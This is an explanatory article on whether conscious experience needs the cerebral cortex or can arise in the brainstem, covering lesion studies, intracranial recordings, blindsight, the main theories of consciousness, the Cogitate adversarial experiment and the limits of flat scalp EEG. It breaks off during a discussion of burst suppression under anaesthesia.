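# Which brain structures conscious experience requires, and what that implies about physical substrates

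## The question, the brain parts and the recordings

The neuroscience of consciousness studies how brain activity relates to experience, such as seeing a colour, feeling a pain or being afraid. One of its oldest questions is where in the brain experience arises. The brain's large folded outer sheet, the cerebral cortex, surrounds a collection of evolutionarily older structures, the subcortex. Most researchers place experience in the cortex but accept that the cortex is not enough on its own, since damage to certain parts of the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, abolishes consciousness. Researchers still disagree about how much the older structures contribute. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* contrasts corticalists, who regard the subcortex as a power supply for the cortex, with subcorticalists, who think it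 can sustain a basic form of experience by itself.

The philosopher Matthias Michel, a corticalist, told the magazine that even the experience of a dim light would require something like the cortex. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued that experience can exist without one, and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms has since argued something similar. Merker credits the cortex with all the richness of human experience and claims only that something simpler can exist without it. Neither he nor Solms thinks the brainstem can replace the cortex. The neuroscientist Anil Seth leans towards corticalism but thinks the evidence does not fully support either side. Corticalism has been so dominant that when Seth and the philosopher Tim Bayne reviewed theories of consciousness in 2022, they gave subcortical ideas one sentence in a sidebar. If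 the subcorticalists are right, experience may extend to fish and to some patients whom doctors class as vegetative. Any claim that minds need a particular physical material would then also have to start from a different part of the brain.

### What counts as an experience

Conscious experience, in the broad sense relevant to this dispute, is any state, however simple, that feels like something to the one who has it. Merker counts a creature that sees as conscious whether or not it is aware that it is seeing. He borrows from Indian tradition a scale of sentience that runs from the bare thought "This" to a self who knows that "this" is affecting it, and he counts every level as conscious. The subcorticalist claim concerns the lowest levels, so someone who used "consciousness" to mean self-reflection could accept everything Merker says about the brainstem and still call the cortex the organ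 of consciousness.

Responding to the environment is not enough for consciousness, however. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) point out that a Venus flytrap and a phone camera both react to their surroundings, and that there is little reason to think either has experiences. They also distinguish the level of consciousness from its contents. The level describes the whole creature. A person is conscious in ordinary wakefulness and unconscious in deep dreamless sleep or a coma. The contents are what the person experiences at a given moment, such as a face or a toothache. Researchers disagree over whether levels form a single scale, and over how far levels and contents vary independently. The distinction still helps in interpreting experiments, because a structure might control the level while adding nothing to the contents.

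### Needing a structure, and being made by it

Researchers test whether activity in a brain structure is necessary for experience by removing or silencing the structure and looking for a loss of experience. They test whether the activity is sufficient by producing it and looking for an experience to arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) stresses that both tests go beyond correlation, which is all that a recording can show. Researchers usually look for the neural correlate of consciousness, which is the smallest set of neural mechanisms that is jointly sufficient for a particular experience. The definition specifies the smallest set because it would be true but uninformative to say that the whole brain is sufficient.

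Sufficiency in this definition assumes certain background conditions, which Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, call enabling factors. The heart must supply the brain with oxygenated blood, and various groups of cells in the brainstem must be active. Oxygen is necessary for experience, but it does not explain why a person sees red rather than green.

Something can enable a process without generating it. A radio plugged into the wall goes silent if the mains supply is cut, but the mains supply does not make the music, and the radio would play the same song on batteries. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, a 2014 paper, applies the same reasoning to the brain: if the substrate of an experience could somehow arise without a given prerequisite, the experience would be present and unchanged. Corticalists think this is true of the brainstem, while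 subcorticalists disagree. Coma after brainstem damage cannot settle the dispute because both views predict it, just as a radio goes silent whether it is unplugged or its loudspeaker is smashed. Cleeremans and colleagues list the role of the brainstem's arousal systems as an open debate.

Evidence from damage to the cortex has a similar weakness, because a deficit after the damage need not measure what the cortex alone contributes. In 1966 the physiologist James Sprague removed the rear visual areas of the cortex from one side of cats' brains. The cats stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of their field of view, as if blind there. Sprague then removed the superior colliculus (a structure in the midbrain's roof that directs the eyes and head towards things) on the side opposite the first injury, and the cats began to orient towards objects in the "blind" half again. Merker's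 explanation is that losing the cortex had thrown the surviving colliculus out of balance, partly through inhibitory signals that cross from the other side of the brain, and that the second injury partly restored the balance. The apparent blindness was therefore partly due to impaired brainstem function. The cats could now locate moving things but could not tell patterns apart, and their behaviour does not show whether they had visual experiences.

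Redundancy and rewiring also make it harder to tell which structures experience requires. After an injury, other regions may take over the damaged region's function, and in blind people the "visual" cortex processes sound, number and language. A structure can therefore support an experience in every healthy person without being necessary for it.

### The parts of the brain

Most of the cortex is neocortex, a sheet of six cell layers. Anatomists divide each half of it into frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital lobes. The first stages of visual processing take place in the occipital lobe, at the back. The thalamus, below the cortex and near the centre of the brain, passes sensory signals up to the cortex and helps to regulate wakefulness. The hypothalamus, underneath the thalamus, coordinates motivated behaviour such as feeding, defence, sex and the care of young.

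The brainstem consists, from the bottom up, of the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that stimulating small groups of cells in the pons and midbrain activated an animal's entire cortex. Damage there could leave animals drowsy or comatose. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* (2025) describes the network responsible, which runs from the brainstem through the thalamus and hypothalamus to the cortex. Subcorticalists focus mainly on the upper brainstem. Merker's candidate system extends from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the diencephalon, which contains the thalamus and hypothalamus. A more recent statement of the view, *When does consciousness arise?* (2026), emphasises the arousal networks and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region which it links to whether a state feels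 good or bad.

The cerebellum, at the back of the head, plays little part in the debate, although it holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. According to Tononi and Koch, people who lose nearly all of it move unsteadily and slur their speech but do not complain of any loss of consciousness. The number of neurons in a structure is evidently, on its own, a poor guide to whether consciousness requires that structure.

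The hippocampus and the amygdala cause the most confusion, because they lie deep in the temporal lobe and writers often group them with the subcortex. The hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories of events, is cortex. It belongs to the allocortex, an older type with fewer layers than the neocortex. *Unforgettable* (2017), a pictorial essay on hippocampal anatomy, gives the allocortex three to five layers. In the fetus, the hippocampus starts as a flat plate along the inner side of the temporal lobe and curls inwards as the neocortex expands. DeKraker, Haast and colleagues (2022), whose software unfolds the hippocampus, note in *Automated hippocampal unfolding for morphometry and subfield segmentation with HippUnfold* that brain-imaging researchers typically model it as a subcortical lump, although it is a folded ribbon between half a millimetre and two millimetres thick.

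The amygdala, which has a large role in fear and emotional learning, is harder to classify. It is a cluster of nuclei (compact groups of nerve cells) with different origins. Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022), in *Refocusing neuroscience*, trace most of its basolateral part to the embryonic division that also forms the cortex, and most of its central and medial parts to the division that forms the basal ganglia, a set of subcortical structures involved in choosing and controlling actions. The basolateral nuclei resemble the deeper layers of the neocortex in their cells, chemistry and gene activity. James, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *The proto-cortical amygdala*, go further and argue that these nuclei work as an early form of neocortex. Their proposal is about evolution and function, and the nuclei do not form layers as the neocortex does, but it shows that calling the amygdala "subcortical"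 does little to settle how it should be classified.

| Structure | Deep in the brain? | Cortex or subcortex? |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Mostly near the surface | Cortex, six layers |
| Hippocampus | Yes | Cortex (allocortex) |
| Amygdala, basolateral part | Yes | Usually labelled subcortical, but shares an embryonic origin with cortex |
| Amygdala, central and medial parts | Yes | Mostly subcortical |
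| Thalamus, hypothalamus, brainstem | Yes | Subcortical |

"Deep" therefore refers to location, while "subcortical" refers to the kind of tissue. If a patient had an experience while the hippocampus was active and the neocortex was silent, that would count against the view that all experience needs the neocortex. It would not show that experience can occur without any kind of cortex, and it would be even weaker evidence about the brainstem.

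### Four ways that cortex and brainstem might share the work

Merker sketches four possible arrangements, which differ in where the brain brings information together to make a conscious state. In all four, the brainstem sends enabling activation up to the cortex during normal waking life, so none conflicts with what Moruzzi and Magoun found.

In the simplest arrangement, which is fully corticocentric, connections between areas of the cortex carry out the integration that consciousness requires. A variant routes those connections through a relay below the cortex, probably in the thalamus. The integration still happens in the cortex but would fail without the relay. Merker calls the next arrangement centrencephalic, after a proposal that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper published in 1954. In this arrangement, a system in the upper brainstem supplies an essential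 component of consciousness by interacting with the cortex. In the last arrangement, the brainstem supports a simple, "primary" consciousness without any cortex. Merker believes this happens in some children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of their cerebral hemispheres before birth.

Penfield and Jasper drew on some 750 epilepsy operations they performed under local anaesthetic. Patients kept talking while the surgeons removed large pieces of cortex, and none of the removals that Merker illustrates interrupted consciousness, even while it was under way. But each patient kept a good deal of cortex. The operations show that consciousness could continue without those particular pieces, and the remaining cortex may have sustained it. Penfield and Jasper denied that their central system functioned independently of the cortex.

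Most findings fit more than one of these arrangements. If silencing the thalamus abolished experience, for instance, the thalamus could be an enabling condition, a relay or part of the central system. Only an experience in someone with no functioning cortex would single out the brainstem-alone arrangement, and even that would not show how a healthy brain works. A healthy person's experience might depend on cortex and brainstem together, while a simpler kind survived the loss of the cortex. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) takes roughly this position. It proposes that the upper brainstem and thalamus may be enough for basic arousal, in which it includes the feeling of pain, but that more complex forms of consciousness need the cortex.

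### What the recordings measure

Scalp EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's summed electrical activity from electrodes on the head. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but locates them poorly, because different arrangements of activity inside the brain can produce the same pattern at the scalp. It is also less sensitive to activity deep in the brain than to activity near the surface.

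For intracranial recording, surgeons lay strips or grids of electrodes on the surface of the cortex, or pass thin probes into deeper regions. Fine wires at the tip of a probe can pick up single nerve cells. According to Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, the signals are ten to a hundred times clearer than those from scalp EEG. Nearly all the patients have epilepsy that drugs do not control, and doctors place the electrodes where they suspect that seizures begin, which leaves many areas unsampled. An electrode can also pick up signals that have spread passively from elsewhere, which researchers reduce by subtracting the signal at a neighbouring contact.

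Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain and locates activity well. But it measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, which follow nerve activity too slowly to show the order in which regions respond.

### Why report matters, and what is lost without it

None of these instruments detects experience. To learn how a pattern of brain activity relates to consciousness, a researcher needs independent evidence of what the subject experienced. The standard evidence is a report, which is any deliberate response, spoken or manual, by which people communicate their own state. Reports have priority because they express the subject's own view of an experience that nobody else can observe. But Stockart and colleagues warn that the brain activity involved in preparing and making a report can be mistaken for activity that underlies the experience. Some experimenters therefore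 don't ask for a report, and instead infer what people perceived from involuntary eye movements or compare stimuli of different strengths.

Experience can also occur without report outside the laboratory. A sleeper may dream vividly, say nothing, and forget the dream by morning. Infants and animals cannot describe anything. This matters in practice for brain-injured patients. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) tested 353 adults at six centres. They asked each patient to do things such as imagine playing tennis, and looked for a matching response on fMRI or EEG. Of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) followed the instructions in their heads. About half of those 60 had already shown other signs of awareness at the bedside, such as following things with their eyes, but the rest had a diagnosis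 of coma or vegetative state.

The tests also missed many people. Of 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly, more than 60% showed no response on either test. So a negative result is very weak evidence that a patient lacks a working mind, though a positive result is strong evidence of one. The task also requires language, memory and sustained attention, so a patient who could feel pain but do nothing else would fail it.

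People report their experiences through language and deliberate action, which depend heavily on the cortex, so any experience that the brainstem produced alone would go unreported. The standard test, which relies on reports, is therefore unavailable in the cases that could best support the subcorticalists. Solms relies on behaviour instead, and argues that children born without a cortex show their feelings in the same way that dogs and cats do. Michel replies that much of human behaviour happens without experience. In blindsight, for example, people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things that they insist they cannot see.

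## Experiments on seen and unseen stimuli, and the case for the cortex

Blindsight is one part of the case for the cortex, but most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on vision. In these experiments, people are shown the same image repeatedly and see it only some of the time. A first wave of activity passes through the visual cortex whether or not they see the image. The responses that accompany seeing come later, when cortical areas have begun to send signals back to one another. A corticalist can therefore argue that if activity in the visual cortex is sometimes not enough for a person to see the image, activity in the midbrain alone is unlikely to be enough.

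### The contrast method

Researchers call the basic design the contrastive approach. The experimenter adjusts a stimulus, for example by making it fainter, until the person notices it on some trials and misses it on others. The experimenter then shows the stimulus many times at that setting, and the person says each time whether they saw it. The experimenter sorts the brain recordings into "seen" and "unseen" trials and compares them. Because the stimulus was physically the same on every trial, it cannot explain any difference between the two sets of recordings.

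Masking is another way to hide a stimulus. The experimenter flashes a word and immediately follows it with a second image, which keeps the person from seeing the word. But experimenters have usually made the word visible or invisible by changing the timing of the mask, so the two conditions again differ physically. Stockart and colleagues note that researchers have been moving to faint, unmasked stimuli for this reason.

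Even with identical stimuli, seen and unseen trials differ in more than experience. People are more likely to see a faint face when they are alert, attentive or expecting one. Brain activity related to these states can be mistaken for activity related to the experience itself, and so can activity related to the reports, decisions and memories that follow. Experimenters have mainly tried to separate the experience from what comes after it. In one design, people do a task at the centre of a screen while other images appear, unnoticed, to the side. Once the experimenter tells them about the images, they see them but don't have to respond to them. Fewer studies have tried to separate an experience from the attention and alertness that come before it.

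Seen stimuli also tend to evoke stronger signals in the brain. Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau regard signal strength as a confound. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026) questions that view. If a strong signal is part of what makes an experience, an experimenter who equalises signal strength removes some of what the experiment was meant to find.

### One experiment on faint faces

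An experiment from Stockart and colleagues' group shows how researchers deal with the problem of report. The group recorded from electrodes deep in the brains of 29 epilepsy patients, across all the lobes of the cortex, while the patients looked at faces close to the limit of visibility. The task had three versions. In one, patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face. In another, they waited before answering. In the third, they only watched faces shown at two intensities, and the researchers assumed that they would see the stronger faces more often.

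The team measured high gamma activity, a fast component of the signal that reflects how much neurons near an electrode are firing. They trained a decoder, a program that learns to tell two patterns of activity apart, to distinguish seen from unseen faces in the button-press version, then applied it to the other versions. It could predict the delayed answers from activity in every region examined, so it had not simply learned to detect preparation for a hand movement. When patients only watched, it could still tell stronger faces from weaker ones using activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not in the parietal or frontal cortex.

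This is good evidence that the signal in the ventral visual cortex does not come from reporting. It is weaker evidence that the signal is the experience, because the faces in the watching task differed physically and nobody asked the patients which ones they had seen. The negative result in the frontal and parietal cortex is harder to interpret. People pay less attention when they have nothing to do, so the patients may have missed more of the faces. Each electrode also pools the activity of many neurons, so it can miss a small group that matters. In one patient with much finer electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, Pereira and colleagues found single neurons that responded more to vibrations the patient felt than to those the patient missed. Their responses still varied with the strength of the vibration when no report was needed.

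### What changes in the cortex

Intracranial studies with masks found a similar division between early and late activity. In 2009, Gaillard and colleagues showed words to ten patients. Sites in the occipital and temporal lobes responded early to every word, masked or not. From about 200 milliseconds, visible words produced stronger responses at these sites, longer-lasting activity in the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the frontal lobe) and more synchrony between distant cortical areas. In the same year, Fisch and colleagues studied 11 patients and found that responses at sites specialised for faces or other categories began to differ between recognised and unrecognised images at about 150 milliseconds. The response to recognised images increased non-linearly, as if it crossed a threshold.

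It is less clear whether the later visual activity is part of the experience or a precursor to it. Aru and colleagues (2012) raised the reported visibility of degraded pictures in two ways, by improving the image and by showing patients a clear version beforehand. Of seven sites in the higher visual cortex, six responded to the better image and none to the earlier viewing, so the team concluded that these areas were not part of the neural correlate. Stockart and colleagues point out that the earlier viewing may have changed what the patients said without changing what they saw. Other results support the case for the visual cortex. When Baroni and colleagues asked five patients to rate how visible hidden faces were, activity in the fusiform gyrus, a face-sensitive area on the underside of the temporal lobe, followed the ratings more closely than it followed the strength of the image.

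The prefrontal cortex also responds more to seen stimuli than to unseen ones. Fang and colleagues made patients wait 650 milliseconds before they could prepare an answer, and found that the difference remained. Its onset times fell into two clusters, and the team suggested that the earlier cluster reflects perception and the later one reflects what follows it. The delay kept patients from preparing a movement, but they could still decide during the wait whether they had seen anything.

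Studies of touch and hearing have found broadly similar results. In 30 patients who received weak pulses to a nerve in the arm, activity in the parietal operculum, a fold of cortex above the temporal lobe, best distinguished felt from unfelt pulses, and did so in an all-or-none way. In 31 patients who listened for faint sounds, the response to unheard sounds stayed mostly in the auditory cortex, while the response to heard sounds spread to frontal, insular and occipital areas.

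Researchers have also recorded single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. In 2002 Kreiman and colleagues showed 14 patients a picture and then flashed a different one to the other eye, which made the original picture vanish from experience. Neurons that preferred the original picture responded to it only while patients saw it. But in a later study with 21 patients, which hid pictures by overloading attention, many medial temporal neurons still responded to pictures that patients reported not seeing, though more weakly and later than to pictures they saw. Medial temporal activity can evidently represent a picture without the person seeing it.

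### The thalamus

Deep electrodes have recently allowed the same kind of comparison below the cortex. Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, recorded from the thalamus of seven patients as they looked for faint faces. A signal the team named the thalamic awareness potential appeared about 250 milliseconds after faces the patients saw, but not after faces they missed. The patients reported what they saw during these recordings, although other parts of the study used eye measurements in place of reports. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* describes recordings from single neurons during brain surgery on awake patients, who said whether they had felt a weak vibration on the palm. Some neurons in the thalamus, and in the subthalamic nucleus just below it, responded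 differently to vibrations the patients felt and those they missed.

The result that has attracted the most attention came from Fang and colleagues in 2025. Their five patients had electrodes in the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex as part of treatment for persistent headaches, according to Young (2025), in *New study identifies gateway to conscious perception*. The patients watched for a circle of vertical lines that varied in contrast, and answered with an eye movement that the task kept them from preparing in advance. Activity in the thalamus differed between seen and unseen circles from about 200 milliseconds. The difference was earlier and stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei than in the ventral nuclei. An analysis of the timing suggested that the intralaminar and medial nuclei influenced the lateral prefrontal cortex, not the reverse.

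Fang's team concluded that these nuclei act as a gate to conscious perception. Four of the team also co-wrote a commentary, *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the finding as overturning the idea that the cortex is the centre of perception. This claim goes further than the data. The study had electrodes only in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex, so it could not show that the thalamus responded before the visual cortex, where Fisch's team had seen differences at 150 milliseconds. A gate could also control what reaches consciousness without being where the experience takes place. The results are at least as consistent with the thalamus acting as a relay for the cortex as with it helping to generate experience. Stockart and colleagues accept the description of a gate but say it remains open whether the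 thalamic response is part of the neural correlate, a precursor or a consequence.

Only intervention can distinguish these possibilities. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025) reports an attempt that directed ultrasound at different parts of the thalamus. Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025) propose a wider research programme using ultrasound in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*. Michel co-authored the proposal, although he and Daniel Freeman disagree about where consciousness arises.

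### Blindsight and Michel's inference

The recordings show where activity differs when a person sees something, but not what a brain could do without those areas. Michel turns to blindsight for that, which involves damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex. The damage affects part of the field of view, but some patients do better than chance when an experimenter asks them to guess about something there. Scientific American mentions counterparts in hearing and smell, "deaf hearing" and "blindsmell".

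Visual signals pass through subcortical structures before they reach the cortex. When part of the visual cortex is missing, signals from the eye still affect what a person does, but the person reports no experience. Michel infers that a creature's useful responses to its surroundings do not show that it experiences them. A fish that dodges a net, or a child without a cortex who smiles at a voice, might be like the blindsight patient, but with no experience of anything. Michel attributes experience to other mammals, which have a cortex, and to birds, because a part of their brain called the pallium does a similar job. Nieder's *Consciousness without cortex* describes recordings from crows that show a neural correlate of consciousness in the pallium. Michel does not attribute experience to fish or insects, which he thinks lack an equivalent.

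Michel makes a more general argument in *Consciousness doesn't do that*. People often conclude that a task needs consciousness because they are conscious whenever they do it, a mistake he calls the "Consciousness-Only" fallacy. For example, someone who freezes and sweats as a car bears down on them naturally assumes that the feeling of fear caused the reaction. On a model that Michel takes from the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, an unconscious threat detector causes it. He applies the same caution to trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two stimuli separated by a gap in time. In people, this learning seems to depend on awareness, so some researchers take it as a sign of consciousness in animals.

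Blindsight supports one part of this argument better than the rest. It is an example of behaviour without reported experience, so anyone who infers a child's pleasure from a smile needs a further reason. But a blindsight patient has lost one area of cortex and kept nearly all the others, including other visual areas that still receive signals from the eye. Those areas may be guiding the patient's guesses. If so, blindsight is a case of cortical processing without experience, and provides little evidence about what subcortical structures can do. Cleeremans and colleagues also note that critics dispute the standard interpretation. People differ in how much evidence they want before they say "I saw it", and a patient with a faint and unfamiliar impression might well answer no.

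The patient's denial of seeing is also only a report, and the patient would not report an experience confined to the midbrain. Blindsight therefore weakens the argument from behaviour to experience, but it does not show that the subcortex has no experience.

### Whether vision is a good model for feelings

Solms thinks the field began in the wrong place by starting with vision, which can happen without experience. He takes feelings to be intrinsically conscious, since a pain that nobody feels is hardly a pain. He told Scientific American that if researchers had started with feeling there "would have been no mystery to begin with". He thinks feelings evolved when animals came to have many competing needs, such as eating, sleeping and avoiding predators, and had to keep deciding which came first, a problem much older than the cortex.

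The reply is persuasive as a criticism of the evidence. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) checked 57 experiments relevant to theories of consciousness for content that people would find pleasant or unpleasant. None had such content by their main criteria, and 6 did by the loosest criteria they could justify. They selected the experiments for relevance and did not survey the whole field, but the shortage of such content is still large. Findings about faint faces and striped circles may not apply to hunger or fear.

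It is weaker as an argument that the brainstem produces feelings. If a state counts as a feeling only when someone feels it, the brainstem's responses to threat and injury may not be feelings, and under LeDoux's model they need not be. Even when an animal avoids damage and weighs the risk of pain against a reward, a researcher still has to show that it feels anything. Solms's definition does not settle whether a child or a fish feels such responses, but it does show what sort of evidence would help. Michel has said that he would be "blown away" if a person who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex got it back during subcortical stimulation.

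The contrast method also has a limit that helps the subcorticalists. People are conscious even on trials when they miss the faint face, since they still see the room, hear the equipment and feel the chair. Comparing seen and unseen trials therefore can't reveal what makes them conscious at all, because that is present on both. The comparison would pick out the cortex whether the upper brainstem supplied a simple background of experience and the cortex added the face, or the cortex did everything and the brainstem only kept the cortex awake.

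### What the main theories require of the cortex

Corticalism also draws support from the leading theories of consciousness. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues), in which proponents of five of these theories set out their commitments, describes all five as relying mainly on the cortex. The theories differ over what the cortex has to do, and so over what should happen if its neurons stop firing.

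According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the brain does most of its work unconsciously in specialised systems. A piece of information becomes conscious when it triggers "ignition", a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity that makes the information available to all those systems at once. Neurons with long connections, mainly in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex, broadcast the information. Ignition cannot happen in a silent cortex, so the theory predicts no conscious access to anything in that state. It does allow for short quiet periods after ignition, when activity may die down while the brain holds the information in a latent form, perhaps in temporarily altered connections, until something changes.

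Recurrent processing theory, which Victor Lamme defends, has fewer requirements, since neither attention nor the prefrontal cortex is necessary for experience. According to the theory, signals sweep forward through the visual areas in a fraction of a second, and this can be enough to identify a face without any experience. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the two interact. Without activity in the visual cortex, there is no such interaction and no conscious vision. However, Lamme describes the mechanism by its function, and he writes in his entry in the comparison that animals as distant from us as insects could share it. Insects have no cortex, so the theory's basic claim seems to allow for recurrent processing in other structures.

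According to dendritic integration theory, consciousness depends on individual pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, combining signals from the senses with feedback from other parts of the brain. If these cells stop working, they can't combine the signals, so the theory predicts no experience. Testing the theory requires recordings from inside or very near individual neurons, which the larger electrodes used in most patients cannot provide.

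Giulio Tononi, the founder of integrated information theory, and his colleagues identify an experience with the way the parts of a system affect one another, which they measure with a quantity called phi. They think phi is probably highest in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, across the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. On this theory, consciousness depends on neurons being ready to influence one another, even if they aren't firing. The theory aims to explain why consciousness fades in deep sleep, although neurons remain active, and during generalised seizures, when they fire intensely together. By the same reasoning, a quiet cortex might be conscious if its neurons could still respond. A cortex that had gone quiet for lack of oxygen would presumably have lost that readiness and so have no experience, but a silent EEG alone would not distinguish the two cases.

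### The Cogitate test

In the largest attempt to choose between two of these theories, supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with neutral researchers in the Cogitate consortium. They agreed in advance on an experiment, what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results from 256 people. fMRI was used for 120 of them, magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, for 102, and electrodes inside the skull for 34 patients.

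Participants saw clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, which faced left, right or forward and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for particular targets, such as one face and one object, and the researchers focused on the images that required no response. The experiment included no unseen images and was meant to test whether the activity each theory considers necessary was present while people clearly saw something.

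The researchers first tried to decode what a person was seeing from electrodes in different parts of the cortex. Using the posterior electrodes, they could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for about as long as the image was on the screen. Using the prefrontal electrodes, they reached about 70% (guessing would give 50%), and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. They could decode the direction a face was pointing from the posterior electrodes but not from the prefrontal ones, although people could plainly see it. Adding prefrontal data to posterior data did not improve the decoding.

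The next predictions concerned how the brain keeps an experience going. Integrated information theory predicted that posterior activity would last as long as the image. Activity lasted that long at 25 of 657 posterior electrodes, enough to pass the agreed test, though information about the direction of a face faded after half a second. Workspace theory predicted a prefrontal burst when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared, but none of the 655 showed both bursts. This was the most serious result against workspace theory, because experience obviously changes when a face is replaced by a blank screen.

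The remaining prediction was about communication between areas. Integrated information theory required sustained synchrony within the posterior cortex, but the researchers did not find it. Only 12 electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas, which makes the absence less certain. Ferrante and colleagues still regard this result as the most direct challenge to the theory. The agreed measure did not support workspace theory either. In a later exploratory analysis using a different measure, the team did find brief links between the prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces and objects.

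The results therefore weakened both theories, and the consortium declined to name a winner. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. The Cogitate results don't bear on the dispute with the subcorticalists, because the competing predictions concerned different parts of the cortex. Merker could accept every result. He already holds that the cortex supplies the detail of what people see, so he would expect a decoder to find faces and objects there, and the experiment had no condition in which the brainstem functioned without the cortex.

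## Brain activity beneath a flat scalp EEG

The missing condition is a cortex that has stopped working above a brainstem that still works. How well a person with a flat scalp EEG meets it depends on how much brain activity scalp electrodes miss. Recordings from inside the skull have found a good deal of such activity, mostly in the hippocampus but sometimes in the neocortex.

### Why scalp electrodes miss activity

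EEG electrodes mainly pick up the small voltages that arise when neurons receive signals from other neurons. A single neuron's voltage is far too weak to register at the scalp, so a visible wave requires many neurons to be active at the same moment. Their combined signal spreads passively through brain tissue, fluid, bone and skin, a process called volume conduction. The signal from a simple source, with one positive and one negative end, weakens with the square of the distance. The skull also blurs the signal because it conducts electricity poorly.

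Whether a scalp EEG detects cortical activity depends as much on the area of active cortex as on its depth. Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans*, review studies of epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the scalp and inside the skull at the same time. For more than 50 years, neurologists have assumed that about 6 cm² of cortex (a patch roughly 2.5 cm across) must discharge together before anything shows at the scalp. In one of the studies, scalp electrodes detected 90% of the epileptic discharges that covered more than 10 cm², 10% of those that covered less, and none that covered under 6 cm². A later simulation suggested that the electrode grids on the brain's surface had distorted these figures, and put the minimum at 4 to 8 cm². *A Translational Study on Acute Traumatic Brain Injury* gives a range of 8 to 15 cm² for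 the patterns that EEG readers recognise as seizures. Very fast oscillations may be an exception, as *Scalp ripples as prognostic biomarkers of epileptogenicity in pediatric surgery* argues that they can reach the scalp from smaller patches.

Epileptic discharges are unusually large and well synchronised. Ordinary activity over the same area would be harder to detect, so these thresholds are probably too low for most brain activity.

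Even a large group of synchronised neurons can be undetectable at the scalp if their fields cancel. The neocortex is folded, and neurons on opposite walls of a fold point in opposite directions, so the voltage from one wall can offset the voltage from the other. The amygdala's cells point in many directions, so it may have a closed field, meaning that little of the cells' combined signal escapes the structure.

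The hippocampus is deep, small and tightly curled. Pigorini and colleagues mention a seizure confined to it that measured 1,500 to 2,000 microvolts (millionths of a volt) on the electrodes inside, but only about 15 to 20 microvolts at the scalp, a hundred times less. At the same ratio, a hippocampal rhythm of 100 microvolts would measure 1 microvolt at the scalp. Researchers can sometimes recover such traces by averaging many scalp segments, but they need a deep electrode to detect the discharges and time each segment to one of them.

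### When an EEG counts as flat

Clinicians call an EEG flat, or isoelectric, when its voltage stays below a set limit, usually 2 microvolts. *Surgery on the aortic arch and feasibility of electroencephalography (SAFE) monitoring*, a protocol for a study of newborns having heart surgery, requires activity to stay under that level for three minutes.

*Between life and death* (Charpier, 2023), a review of what happens in the brain as it loses oxygen, notes that researchers usually accept voltages up to tens of microvolts as flat, and that the limit varies with the author and the equipment. The hippocampal seizure above would exceed the 2-microvolt limit but could count as flat under a looser one. Because the limit varies, Charpier considers voltage an ambiguous criterion, and thinks that only recordings from the neurons underneath can confirm that the brain is electrically silent. Doctors almost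 never have such recordings, so "flat" describes what a particular set of electrodes picked up at a particular sensitivity.

### From slow waves to a flat line

Most of what researchers know about flat EEGs comes from anaesthesia, because they can deepen it in steps and then reverse it. *Human Brain Activity Patterns beyond the Isoelectric Line of Extreme Deep Coma* (Kroeger, Florea and Amzica, 2013) describes how the EEG changes as cats breathe higher concentrations of the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. An awake cat's EEG shows small, fast waves, mostly above 15 per second. At 1% isoflurane, large slow waves replace them, as in deep sleep. At 2%, the EEG begins to alternate between bursts of large waves and flat stretches, and at 3% it stays flat.

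The alternating pattern is called burst suppression. In people, bursts typically last several seconds and recur several times a minute, according to *Diversity of electroencephalographic patterns during propofol-induced burst suppression*. Besides anaesthesia, the pattern occurs in coma, severe cooling, loss of blood supply to the brain and some epilepsies of infancy. The flat stretches lengthen as the drug dose, cold or lack of oxygen becomes more severe. In one group of rats, raising isoflurane from 1.5% to 2% added an average of 24 seconds to flat stretches that had lasted about three seconds.

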